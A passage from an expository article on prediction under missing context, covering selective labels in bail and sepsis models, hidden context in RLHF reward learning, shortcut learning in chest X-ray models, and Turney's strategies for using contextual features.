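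In one set of simulations with 500 variables, the usual method had a squared error of 16.6, compared with 12.3 for the two-step method and 11.1 for the doubly robust one. The usual method could be more accurate when confounding was weak, particularly with random forests (averages of many decision trees), because it has less to estimate.

Coston and colleagues used more than 30,000 real hotline calls to test how well each method predicted whether a family would be offered services if the agency investigated. The estimated squared errors were 0.290 for the usual method, 0.249 for the two-step method and 0.248 for the doubly robust one. Because the outcome is yes or no, predicting 50% for every call would give an error of exactly 0.25. The usual method did worse than that and the improved methods barely did better, though Coston and colleagues conclude that their approach could help workers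 identify children at risk.

The error estimates also assume that the records contain every confounder. This can't be checked, because no one knows what an investigation would have found for calls the agency did not investigate. A successor paper, *Debiased Machine Learning for Conformal Prediction of Counterfactual Outcomes Under Runtime Confounding* (2026), produces a range for each outcome instead of a single prediction. It states that the assumptions behind its ranges are untestable.

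### What sensitivity analysis can recover

The two-step method is impossible if no record contains the judge's private information. The remaining option is to find the range of answers compatible with the data. In the bail example, 95 people reoffended and 450 have unknown outcomes. The true rate is 9.5% if none of the 450 would have reoffended and 54.5% if all of them would have. Narrowing that range requires an assumption about the people in jail.

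| Assumption about jailed defendants | Possible reoffending rate for all 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 9.5% to 54.5% |
| At least as risky as released defendants | 17% to 54.5% |
| At least as risky, and at most twice as risky | 17% to 25% |
| At least as risky, and at most three times as risky | 17% to 33% |

*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops this approach for realistic data. The analyst assumes a limit on how far average outcomes can differ between selected and unselected cases with the same recorded inputs. The method then calculates bounds on the predicted risk and measures of the model's performance. The paper recommends basing the limit on knowledge of the field.

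As with the omitted variable bounds, the data cannot show whether the limit is right. Jailed defendants in the example are 2.6 times as risky as released ones, so the range from 17% to 25% excludes the true rate of 30%. The analysis can still show at what point a decision would change. A court with a 25% threshold can safely release everyone with this record only if jailed defendants are less than about twice as risky as released ones, and people who know the court can at least debate whether they are.

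*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) reaches a similar limit in studying whether an algorithm could improve on human decisions. If the decision-maker saw more than the recorded data, the paper can give only a range of answers, and only for particular measures of loss. To give a single answer, it assumes that everyone had some chance of release and that, among people with the same record, release is unrelated to the outcome, which rules out judges like the one in the example.

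Data from several decision-makers can help. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) studies datasets that identify who decided each case. Suppose the court assigns cases at random, and a more lenient judge releases 800 of a similar group of 1,000 defendants. If 200 of those released reoffend, only the 200 jailed defendants' outcomes are unknown. However risky those 200 are, the reoffending rate with everyone released must be between 20% and 40%. But if the court sends harder cases to stricter judges, their defendants are no longer comparable to the lenient judge's.

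Models may also be able to learn from agreement among experts. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes learning from human decisions where the experts are very confident, and from observed outcomes elsewhere. For example, if every judge jails a certain type of defendant, the model treats that type as high-risk. This provides labels where outcomes are missing, but if all the judges share a prejudice, the model will learn it.

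### The bail study and omitted payoffs

In a 2018 study, Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues used differences in leniency between judges to examine whether an algorithm could make better bail decisions. One comparison starts with the defendants whom a lenient judge released, all of whom have known outcomes. The algorithm then jails the riskiest of them until the number still free matches the number a stricter judge released. The researchers can then compare the offences committed by the people the algorithm left free with those committed by the people the stricter judge released.

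In the example, the lenient judge releases 800 people and the stricter one 550, so the algorithm has to select another 250 to jail to match the stricter judge. The 800 have identical records, so it can only choose at random. About 138 of the remaining 550 reoffend, compared with 95 of the 550 released by the stricter judge. If the records were more varied, the algorithm might do better than the stricter judge. Its figure of 138 is also partly due to the lenient judge, who had already jailed 200 high-risk people. If the algorithm had picked 550 people at random from the original 1,000, 165 would have reoffended.

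Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that the potential gains were large. In one simulation, the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. These are results from past cases, not from courts that used the algorithm. (Whether people improve decisions by overriding a model is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

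Such a comparison can also be unfair to judges because they may have aims that the predicted outcome leaves out, which Kleinberg and colleagues call omitted payoffs. Suppose one defendant has a 30% chance of shoplifting and another a 20% chance of committing a violent assault. An algorithm that predicts any new offence will rank the first defendant as riskier. A judge who considers an assault ten times as harmful as shoplifting will jail the second, whose expected harm is 2 compared with 0.3, even though this looks like a mistake when only offences are counted.

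This error can occur even when both probabilities are exactly right, unlike the error from selective labels. Observing what jailed defendants would have done if released would therefore not correct it.

Kleinberg and colleagues therefore checked some aims that judges might have. They found that the algorithm reduced every category of crime, including violent crime, and that it could achieve its gains while also reducing racial disparities. Concern about particular types of crime or about racial disparities is therefore unlikely to explain the judges' apparent mistakes. But an analyst can check only aims that someone has thought of and that the data can measure. For example, an analyst whose dataset had no information about families could not tell whether a judge was trying to avoid leaving a child without a carer.

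### Hidden context in people's preferences

One way to handle omitted payoffs is to learn people's aims from their choices. Chatbot developers do this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to give higher scores to the ones they prefer, and developers then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. The labels are people's judgments, so they depend on who does the comparing.

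*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies hidden context in these comparisons, meaning anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model. One example is the person's identity, since developers usually pool everyone's answers anonymously. Another is the criterion each person used, if some judged helpfulness and others judged safety. The paper also counts passing influences, such as the day of the week, and errors of judgment as hidden context.

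The main example in "Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" is a chatbot that advises students on applying to university. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a form of American aid for low-income students. Because the chatbot is trained on users' feedback, it learns to mention the grants less often. Most users benefit slightly, but low-income students lose information that they may need to afford a degree.

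Suppose 80% of users slightly prefer answer A, which omits the grants, and 20% strongly prefer answer B, which explains them.

| | Value to 80% of users | Value to 20% of users | Average value | Share who prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 80% |
| Answer B | 0 | 10 | 2.0 | 20% |

B has the higher average value, also called expected utility. But standard reward models assume that the chance of someone preferring a to b depends on a single score û for each:

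P(a preferred to b) = e^û(a) / (e^û(a) + e^û(b)).

This is the Bradley–Terry–Luce model. To match the 80%, it has to score A above B by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. The gap would be the same even if B were worth 1,000 to the minority.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general result. Standard preference learning ranks options by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an option wins a comparison:

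BC(a) = (1/n) Σ_b P(a preferred to b),

where n is the number of options and an option ties with itself. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate points for each rival that a voter ranks lower.

Training raises an option's score if it wins more often than the model predicts and lowers it if it wins less often. The scores settle when each option's predicted average win rate matches its actual one, apart from a small adjustment that keeps scores from growing without limit. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, ranking options by score gives the same order as ranking them by actual win rate. The proof assumes unlimited data, a model flexible enough to give each option any score, and an equal chance of comparing any two options. Real datasets usually compare responses to the same prompt, so the theorem describes an idealised version of RLHF.

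With two options, Borda count is simply majority rule. With more, it can disagree with both the majority and the average value:

| | Value to 60% of people | Value to 40% of people | Average value | Average win rate against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 1.8 | 60% |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 70% |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 20% |

A has the highest average value, and 60% of people prefer it to each alternative, but B ranks first because everyone prefers B to C. Without C, A would rank first, so the ranking of two responses can depend on which other responses people compared. Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that people can gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% pretended to like B least, B's average win rate would fall to 40% and A would win.

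If hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option, as carelessness might, the learned ranking agrees with the ranking by average value. The two rankings can differ when hidden context affects some options more than others, as family income does with grant information.

No algorithm can solve this problem using comparisons alone. In the first example, suppose B were worth 2 to the minority instead of 10. Its average value would fall to 0.4, and A would be the better choice. But everyone would make the same comparisons as before, so no algorithm could tell the two situations apart. Asking people to rate each answer would provide the missing information if everyone used the scale in the same way. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting ratings by least squares recovers the average value, but they warn that giving great weight to people with extreme preferences could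 also be dangerous.

### Learning a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one. A wide range suggests that people disagree about the response, or judged it by different criteria. One version uses a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and predicts that a beats b with probability

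Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The other version assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores. In both, the spread represents hidden context, not a shortage of data, so it can remain even with unlimited comparisons.

In an artificial test, the options were numbers from 0 to 1. Each option below 0.8 was worth its own number. Each option from 0.8 upwards was worth either double its number or nothing, depending on a hidden coin toss, so its average value was also its own number. The option at 0.9 therefore had a higher average value than the one at 0.79. But the option at 0.79 wins 89% of its comparisons and the one at 0.9 wins only half, so ordinary preference learning favours the option at 0.79. The distributional models gave the options above 0.8 a wide range of scores, which correctly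 indicated hidden context.

The main experiment used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. In half of its comparisons, people chose the more helpful and honest response, and in the other half they chose the less harmful one. The combined reward models were trained on both halves without information about which criterion applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a chatbot to give a harmful answer. The jailbreak rate is how often the reward model scores the harmful answer above a safe one. Helpfulness accuracy is how often, on harmless prompts, it gives the higher score to the response people judged more helpful.

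| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, using the mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Evenly spaced scores, using the mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
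| Evenly spaced scores, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious versions rate a response by the bottom 1% of its score distribution. A harmful answer that is also helpful may have a high average score but a wide range, so its lowest scores fall below those of a safe answer. With evenly spaced scores, this method cut the jailbreak rate to about half that of the standard model and lowered helpfulness accuracy by two points. The improvement came entirely from using the lowest scores, since both distributional models did worse than the standard one when they used the mean. The experiment tested only the reward models' preferences, not a chatbot trained with them.

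Siththaranjan and colleagues also measure hidden context across a whole dataset, using r², the share of the variation in scores that the responses explain. For the normal version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on both together. For the other version, the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Combining the criteria lowered r² in both versions, as it should. But the normal version's r² on the combined data was the same as the other version's on the harmlessness data alone. A developer who had only the combined data, with no separate figures for comparison, would therefore struggle to interpret the result.

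The method would not preserve the Pell Grant advice either. With only answers A and B to compare, the version that uses normal distributions learns that the difference between their means is 0.84 times their combined spread. Many pairs of distributions fit this result, and none of them shows how much the minority needs the information. Choosing cautiously would also not help, since each answer is worth nothing to some people.

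### Giving the reward model the context

If the reward model receives the hidden context as input, it no longer has to average over it. In the Pell Grant example, a model given the student's family income could learn to score A higher for high-income students and B higher for low-income ones. It would not need data on how strongly each group felt, because it would not have to weigh one group against the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that a developer could likewise train separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness and then combine them explicitly, if the data record which criterion people used.

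More recent work makes the person or the criterion an input. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) learn a set of features that all users share, then give each user their own weights. For a new user, the model only has to estimate those weights, so a few comparisons may be enough. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) instead gives the reward model a written principle to judge by, so it can rank the same pair of responses differently under different principles.

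Both approaches still depend on getting the context right. A student who shares an account with a wealthier friend could receive advice meant for the friend, and a written principle helps only if it covers what matters in the case. When a single answer has to serve everyone, as on a public information page, someone also has to decide how much weight to give each group's preferences.

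## What happened when deployed models lacked context

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are vague and doctors often miss them. In 2018, Epic Systems, whose records software serves more than half of American patients, released the Epic Sepsis Model, which estimated each hospital patient's risk of sepsis several times an hour. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Outside researchers have since tested the model many times, and Epic has disputed their findings and rebuilt it, so the case is unusually well documented.

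### The sepsis model and doctors' suspicions

In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan checked the Epic Sepsis Model's scores against 38,455 hospital stays, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). They measured its AUC, which is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it. Random guessing would get 0.5. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

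In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh attributed the tool's inaccuracy to its training labels. Epic counted cases as sepsis if hospitals billed them as sepsis, but billing practices differ between hospitals and departments. It also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained this way learns to predict when doctors will recognise sepsis, and doctors miss cases. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one American health agencies use, and excluded scores the model produced after a clinician had intervened.

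Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model raised an alert in 18% of hospital stays but missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays, and only 12% of the alerts were right. Of every 1,000 stays, about 180 had an alert and 70 had sepsis, but only 22 had both.

Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold, suitable for a team that wants to check many patients, and had not tuned the model as a hospital would. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but the AUC would have been the same because it does not depend on a threshold. Epic also said the model would probably have found 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. That is about 7% of the roughly 2,700 stays with sepsis. The researchers had also reported 7%, as a sign of how little the model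 added, so both sides seem to be describing the same patients. Whether finding them justifies nearly 7,000 alerts depends on what else the staff could have done with the time.

In a later study of 77,000 adults at Michigan's hospital, Jenna Wiens and colleagues varied which predictions they counted. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024) gives the results:

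| Predictions counted | AUC |
|---|---|
| All, throughout the stay | 0.87 |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only those before a clinician ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

Blood cultures and antibiotics appear in a patient's record once a doctor starts to worry about sepsis. Wiens and colleagues suspect that the model picked up signs of this worry in the data, so it looked accurate mainly when doctors already knew about the sepsis. The missing context was whether anyone already suspected sepsis.

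That may not explain the whole drop. Patients show fewer signs of illness early on, so any model would do worse with early data, even one that never saw a doctor's order. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to retrain the model without those orders and test it over the same periods. Whatever the cause, 0.53 is useless to a hospital that wants an early warning. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*, a separate study comparing Epic's model with other scoring systems also found that Epic's seemed to predict sepsis long after clinicians had suspected it and acted. Epic replied that its model had been the most accurate in that comparison, which doesn't answer the point about timing.

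Neither of the two Michigan studies measured harm to patients. The researchers inferred that treatment could be delayed and that staff could learn to ignore alerts, both of which are plausible. There is also some evidence of benefit. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* mentions a sample of 11,500 patients in which Epic's system was associated with a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths, though other changes in the hospital could also explain that association.

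The model's accuracy also varied from hospital to hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a comparison of nine hospitals, in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The researchers attribute this to sepsis being harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients. A racing pulse, for example, is weaker evidence of sepsis in a patient on a cancer ward than in someone who was healthy the day before. With only nine hospitals, however, it is hard to know which of their many differences affected the model's accuracy.

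### What changed in the second version

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different algorithm, and Epic trains it on each hospital's own records with a clinical definition of sepsis (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient visits to four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026).

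| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC before the onset of sepsis | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC before clinicians acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Score at which the model caught 60% of the cases tested | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients above that score who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
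| Share of all sepsis cases caught at that score | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

The AUC of Epic's old model at the same places ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The new model also lost only one to three points when the researchers excluded predictions made after the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, so it depends much less on doctors' suspicions. But Epic changed the algorithm, the labels and the training data together, so we can't tell from this comparison which change helped most.

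Local context still matters. A score of 14 at Michigan caught the same share of cases as a score of 37 at Emory, so a hospital that borrowed another's threshold could miss many cases or give its staff too many alerts. The model also needs a blood count to make a reliable prediction in the first hour, and hospitals differ in how quickly they can get one. Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour without a blood count. The last row of the table counts those patients as missed by multiplying 60% by the share of cases that remained. At Michigan, the threshold that caught 60% of the remaining cases caught about 42% of all cases.

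Clinicians' decisions also affect the new labels. The clinical definition counts an infection only if someone ordered both a culture and antibiotics, so a patient with untreated sepsis is labeled as not having sepsis. An alert could also prompt clinicians to place those orders, which would make the alert more likely to be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues found no change in the rate of sepsis after the hospitals installed the model, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. They did not test whether the model saved lives.

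### When staff take a measurement, and why

The sepsis model is an extreme example of a common pattern in medical data, which reflect both the patient's condition and what staff chose to check. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system*, compared the two using data from 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of 272 kinds of laboratory test, whether a doctor had ordered the test was associated with survival over three years, regardless of the result. Their other comparison is more informative, because with so many patients even a trivial association would pass a significance test. For 118 of 174 tests, when doctors ordered the test predicted survival more accurately than the result did.

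A test ordered at three in the morning usually means that someone was worried about the patient. The time of the order therefore reflects some information the doctor had that isn't recorded elsewhere in the data. A model can use the order time as long as doctors keep ordering tests for the same reasons.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have a serious infection. Doctors order a certain blood test for 180 of those 200 and for 80 of the other 800.

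| | Doctors choose whom to test | Hospital tests everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Patients tested | 260 | 1,000 |
| Tested patients with a serious infection | 180 | 200 |
| Chance of a serious infection, given a test | 69% | 20% |

A model that learned from the first column associates an order for the test with danger. If the hospital then starts testing everyone on arrival, the model gives every patient a 69% risk, even though nobody's health has changed.

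*Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues, 2025) formally defines this kind of change. Let X be everything the tests could reveal about a patient, X* the part that is recorded, and Y the outcome. O is the list of tests that staff performed, and E is the time since the patient's last contact with staff. A clinical presence shift is a change in P(E, O) while P(X) and P(Y | X, E, O) stay the same. Because the model receives X* instead of X, both P(X*) and P(Y | X*) can change. The same event can therefore look like both covariate shift and concept shift in the records.

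Jeanselme and colleagues tested how much such a shift harms a model's performance by comparing weekdays with weekends in an intensive care dataset of 31,692 patients. Patients who later did well had fewer tests if they arrived on a weekend. The researchers trained one set of models on weekday patients and another on an equal number of weekend patients, then tested both on other weekend patients. They measured how often the models correctly ranked pairs of patients by survival time.

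Moving from weekdays to weekends changed this figure by only 1 to 2 percentage points on average. The change was 1.6 points for a model that ignored the timing of tests, 1.7 for one that counted tests, and 1.1 for the researchers' own method, which also learns to predict when staff will next test the patient. The standard deviations were around one point, so the gaps between methods are small compared with the noise. These changes are also absolute differences, so chance alone would push them above zero even if the shift did no harm.

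Jeanselme and colleagues conclude that a model transfers less well if it ignores recording practice. Their results only weakly support this, particularly since a model that used recording practice by counting tests did slightly worse than one that ignored it. Weekend patients also have worse outcomes, so recording practice was not the only thing that changed. However, a weekend is a mild test, because the hospital had not adopted a new policy of testing everyone.

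### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

Images also contain traces of how and where they were made. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. They had 158,323 images from the National Institutes of Health, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a hospital network in Indiana. The labels marked pneumonia in 34% of the Mount Sinai images but about 1% of the others.

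| AUC of a model trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both hospitals looked excellent when the test also mixed them. When tested on either hospital alone, it was no better than a model trained only on that hospital, except for a negligible AUC gain of 0.003 at Mount Sinai. In nearly three-quarters of the image pairs used to calculate the AUC on the mixed test, the image with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the image without it came from NIH. A model that recognises the hospital can rank all of those pairs correctly without using any information from the lungs. Zech and colleagues confirmed this with a rule that used only each hospital's pneumonia rate and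 had an AUC of 0.861.

The networks were not told which hospital an image came from, but they could easily detect it from the image itself. A network trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. The metal tokens that technicians often place in the corner to mark left or right differed between hospitals, but most other parts of the image were also enough on their own to identify the hospital. Another network distinguished portable X-rays taken in Mount Sinai's emergency department from those taken in its inpatient wards, without a mistake in 6,254 images. The two departments used different manufacturers' machines, and one stored its images with the colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they went back and looked at the images.

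To test whether the networks used these clues, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients. All had the same overall rate of pneumonia but differed in how many of the cases came from each of the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC, both hospitals together | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
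| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the model scored at the hospitals it was trained on and the worse it scored in Indiana. The rise is clear, but the fall is less certain, because the Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia and the margins of error for 0.641 and 0.732 overlap. In the original comparison, the model trained on both hospitals did better in Indiana than either single-hospital model. Much of its drop from 0.931 at the training hospitals to 0.815 in Indiana is therefore due to the first score being inflated.

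Differences in labelling may also explain some of the results. At Mount Sinai, software labelled an image as pneumonia whenever the radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, while the other two sources were stricter. A model could analyse the lungs in the same way at every site and still lose accuracy because the label "pneumonia" meant something different. Pneumonia was probably also more common among the Mount Sinai patients, many of whom were too ill to leave their beds for an X-ray.

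Zech and colleagues simulated a screening task and never deployed the models, so no patient was harmed. But they describe a danger that testing at other hospitals might miss. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs show a tube. A model that learned to look for tubes could work well at every hospital and still miss the untreated patients in an emergency department. As with the asthma patients whom doctors sent to intensive care, the data show the condition after doctors have already acted on it.

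### Eye clinics, flu searches and house prices

Google developed a model to detect eye damage from diabetes in photographs of the retina, but the model lacked context about the rooms where nurses took the photographs. Emma Beede and colleagues, most of them at Google, watched nurses use it in 11 Thai clinics and published their findings in 2020. The system did not grade photographs of poor quality, and it rejected 21% of the 1,838 it received in the first six months, partly because some clinics had no room that the nurses could darken properly. Patients whose photographs failed had to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean a long journey and time off work.

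The study documented inconvenience and frustration, but no wrong diagnoses. Rejecting bad photographs is a sensible precaution and may have prevented errors. But it led to extra trips for patients when the lighting was poor, a problem that tests on good photographs could not have revealed.

Google Flu Trends estimated the level of flu in the United States from the number of searches for related terms, but it had no information about why people were searching. In 2014, David Lazer and colleagues reported in *Science* that it had overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Healthy people also search for symptoms after seeing alarming news reports, and Google had changed its search engine in ways that encouraged health searches. Alarming news and the changes to the search engine would each alter the probability that someone making the same search had flu.

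Lazer and colleagues also blamed the way Google chose its terms. Google had matched 50 million candidates to only 1,152 data points, so some of the chosen terms probably matched by luck. Outsiders could not measure how much each cause contributed because Google never published the full list of terms. The practical harm was probably limited, since the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention kept collecting reports from doctors.

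Zillow is the least certain example of a failure caused by missing context. The company used price forecasts to buy houses, which it renovated and resold. In November 2021 it closed this house-buying business, wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million and announced that it would cut about a quarter of its staff. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that house prices had proved far less predictable than the company expected. Data on earlier sales could not show that the market was about to cool, and sellers may have known about faults in their houses that the data left out.

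However, press accounts at the time described managers who raised offers above the model's figures to buy more houses. A shortage of builders also slowed renovations, which left Zillow exposed to falling prices for longer. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the loss the model caused without the company's records of what the model recommended and what Zillow then paid.

### Why these cases give no failure rate

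People write about models that fail in interesting ways, so a collection of such cases is poor evidence of how often models fail. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* illustrates the problem. Across studies covering 922,754 patients or visits, the original sepsis model had an average AUC of 0.65, far below Epic's claim. But the review also covers Epic's model for predicting which patients will return to hospital unexpectedly, which had an average AUC of 0.70 in outside studies. Epic had reported 0.73, and a gap that small attracts little attention. Version 2 of the sepsis model also did about as well at the four health systems as Epic had said it would.

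Some failures must also go unreported. Wong and colleagues say that health systems commonly install sepsis models without testing them on their own patients, so those hospitals have no results to publish. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still used the original. To estimate a failure rate, researchers would have to run the same test at a random sample of those organisations. Until they do, the selective labels problem applies to the models themselves, because their accuracy is known only where someone decided to measure it.

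## Building recorded context into a model

When the records include context, a developer still has to decide how to use it. It can change the inputs, the choice of model or the output. In 1990, Katz and colleagues listed four ways of using context, and Turney named them and added a fifth. When Turney later reviewed the published work on learning with context, every paper he had read fitted one or more of the five.

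### Turney's five strategies

Contextual normalisation rescales a feature before it reaches the classifier. It takes the feature x and the context c, and returns

v = (x − μ(c)) / σ(c),

where μ(c) is the average of x in that context and σ(c) is its typical spread. Suppose people at rest average 37 °C and people who have just exercised average 38 °C, each with a spread of 0.5 °C. A reading of 38 °C becomes 2 at rest and 0 after exercise, so a single classifier can treat it as a warning in one case and as ordinary in the other. It matters whose readings go into the averages. If nearly everyone in one context is sick, a typical sick person there scores close to zero, and the normalisation has removed the evidence of illness. For aircraft engines, Turney avoided this by estimating μ and σ from healthy engines only.

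Contextual expansion adds the context to the list of inputs. The classifier receives "38 °C" and "exercised" and returns a prediction, with no separate step for the context. This is the easiest strategy to program, but it works only if the algorithm can learn that exercise changes the meaning of the temperature.

Contextual classifier selection uses the context to pick a classifier, which then predicts from the primary features. In the thermometer example, one classifier would return 90% for a high reading and the other 56%. Each learns only from the cases in its own context, so it has less data than a single classifier would.

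In contextual classification adjustment, a model first makes a prediction from the primary features, and a second step then corrects it for the context. At the clinic where a tenth of the people had exercised, the model gives 84% for a high reading. The second step would raise that to 90% for someone at rest and lower it to 56% for someone who had exercised. The size of the correction also depends on the reading, since a low reading at rest needs almost no change. A hospital can use this strategy on a model that it bought and cannot retrain. Setting a local alert threshold for Epic's sepsis model is a simple version of this strategy.

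Contextual weighting multiplies each feature by a number that reflects how useful the feature is in the context, then passes the rescaled features to the classifier. After exercise, for example, temperature might get a low weight and a cough a high one. A weight of zero removes a feature.

### What Turney's experiments found

Turney tested three of the strategies on the vowel recordings and the hepatitis records. He used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds the most similar past case and copies its label. For the vowels, he trained it on 528 recordings from eight speakers and tested it on 462 from seven others.

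| Strategies used | Vowels correct (of 462) | Hepatitis outcomes correct (of 550) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 258 (56%) | 393 (71%) |
| Expansion | 253 (55%) | 390 (71%) |
| Weighting | 269 (58%) | 393 (71%) |
| Normalisation | 267 (58%) | 454 (83%) |
| Expansion and weighting | 272 (59%) | 391 (71%) |
| Normalisation and expansion | 273 (59%) | 457 (83%) |
| Normalisation and weighting | 295 (64%) | 460 (84%) |
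| All three | 305 (66%) | 464 (84%) |

Using all three strategies raised accuracy from 56% to 66% for vowels and from 71% to 84% for hepatitis. Adding the context as an input slightly lowered accuracy when Turney used it alone. On the vowels, the three strategies gained 15 correct answers in total when he tried them separately and 47 when he combined them. The extra gain from combining them was statistically significant for vowels but not for hepatitis. Turney suggests that normalisation puts the features on equal scales, so that weighting can emphasise the useful ones.

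The hepatitis result is less impressive than it looks. In the public version of the dataset, 123 of the 155 patients survived, so always predicting survival would be right about 79% of the time. The classifier without context did worse than that, at 71%. Nearest-neighbour classifiers are also very sensitive to scale, because a feature that runs from 0 to 100 outweighs one that runs from 0 to 1. Turney reports no test in which he rescaled the hepatitis features without using age, so much of the improvement from 71% to 83% may have come from the rescaling rather than the context.

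The engine experiment did compare normalising for the weather with ordinary kinds of rescaling. Turney trained on engines running in warm weather and tested on engines running in cool weather, then swapped them. The task was to identify which of seven faults an engine had, if any. The nearest-neighbour classifier was correct 38% to 46% of the time with ordinary rescaling, and 53% or 57% of the time with normalising for the weather, depending on how he estimated the averages. This is better evidence that the context itself helped, though it comes from only 242 observations.

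Turney's test of weighting was also narrower than the strategy's definition. Each weight was the feature's spread across different vowels divided by its spread across repetitions of the same vowel. He measured both spreads within each speaker and then averaged them over all speakers. The calculation therefore used the speakers' identities, but every speaker got the same weights, so, as Turney acknowledges, the weights did not change with the context.

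The vowel experiment also shows an advantage of normalisation, which is that it can be applied to new speakers. None of the test speakers appeared in the training data, so Turney could not use the speaker's identity as an input. He could still normalise by speaker, because that requires only recordings of the new speaker and not the correct vowels. However, this would delay a working system, which would have to store speech from each new person until it had enough to calculate an average.

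### Models whose parameters depend on context

An ordinary model uses the same parameters θ, the numbers set by training, for every case. A more general form lets them vary with the context:

y = f(x; θ(c)).

The simplest example is a linear model with an interaction, which is a term that multiplies an input by the context. Let H be 1 for a high reading and E be 1 for someone who has just exercised, with both 0 otherwise. The chance of sickness in the thermometer example, in per cent, is then

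10 + 80H − 10E − 24HE = (10 − 10E) + (80 − 24E)H.

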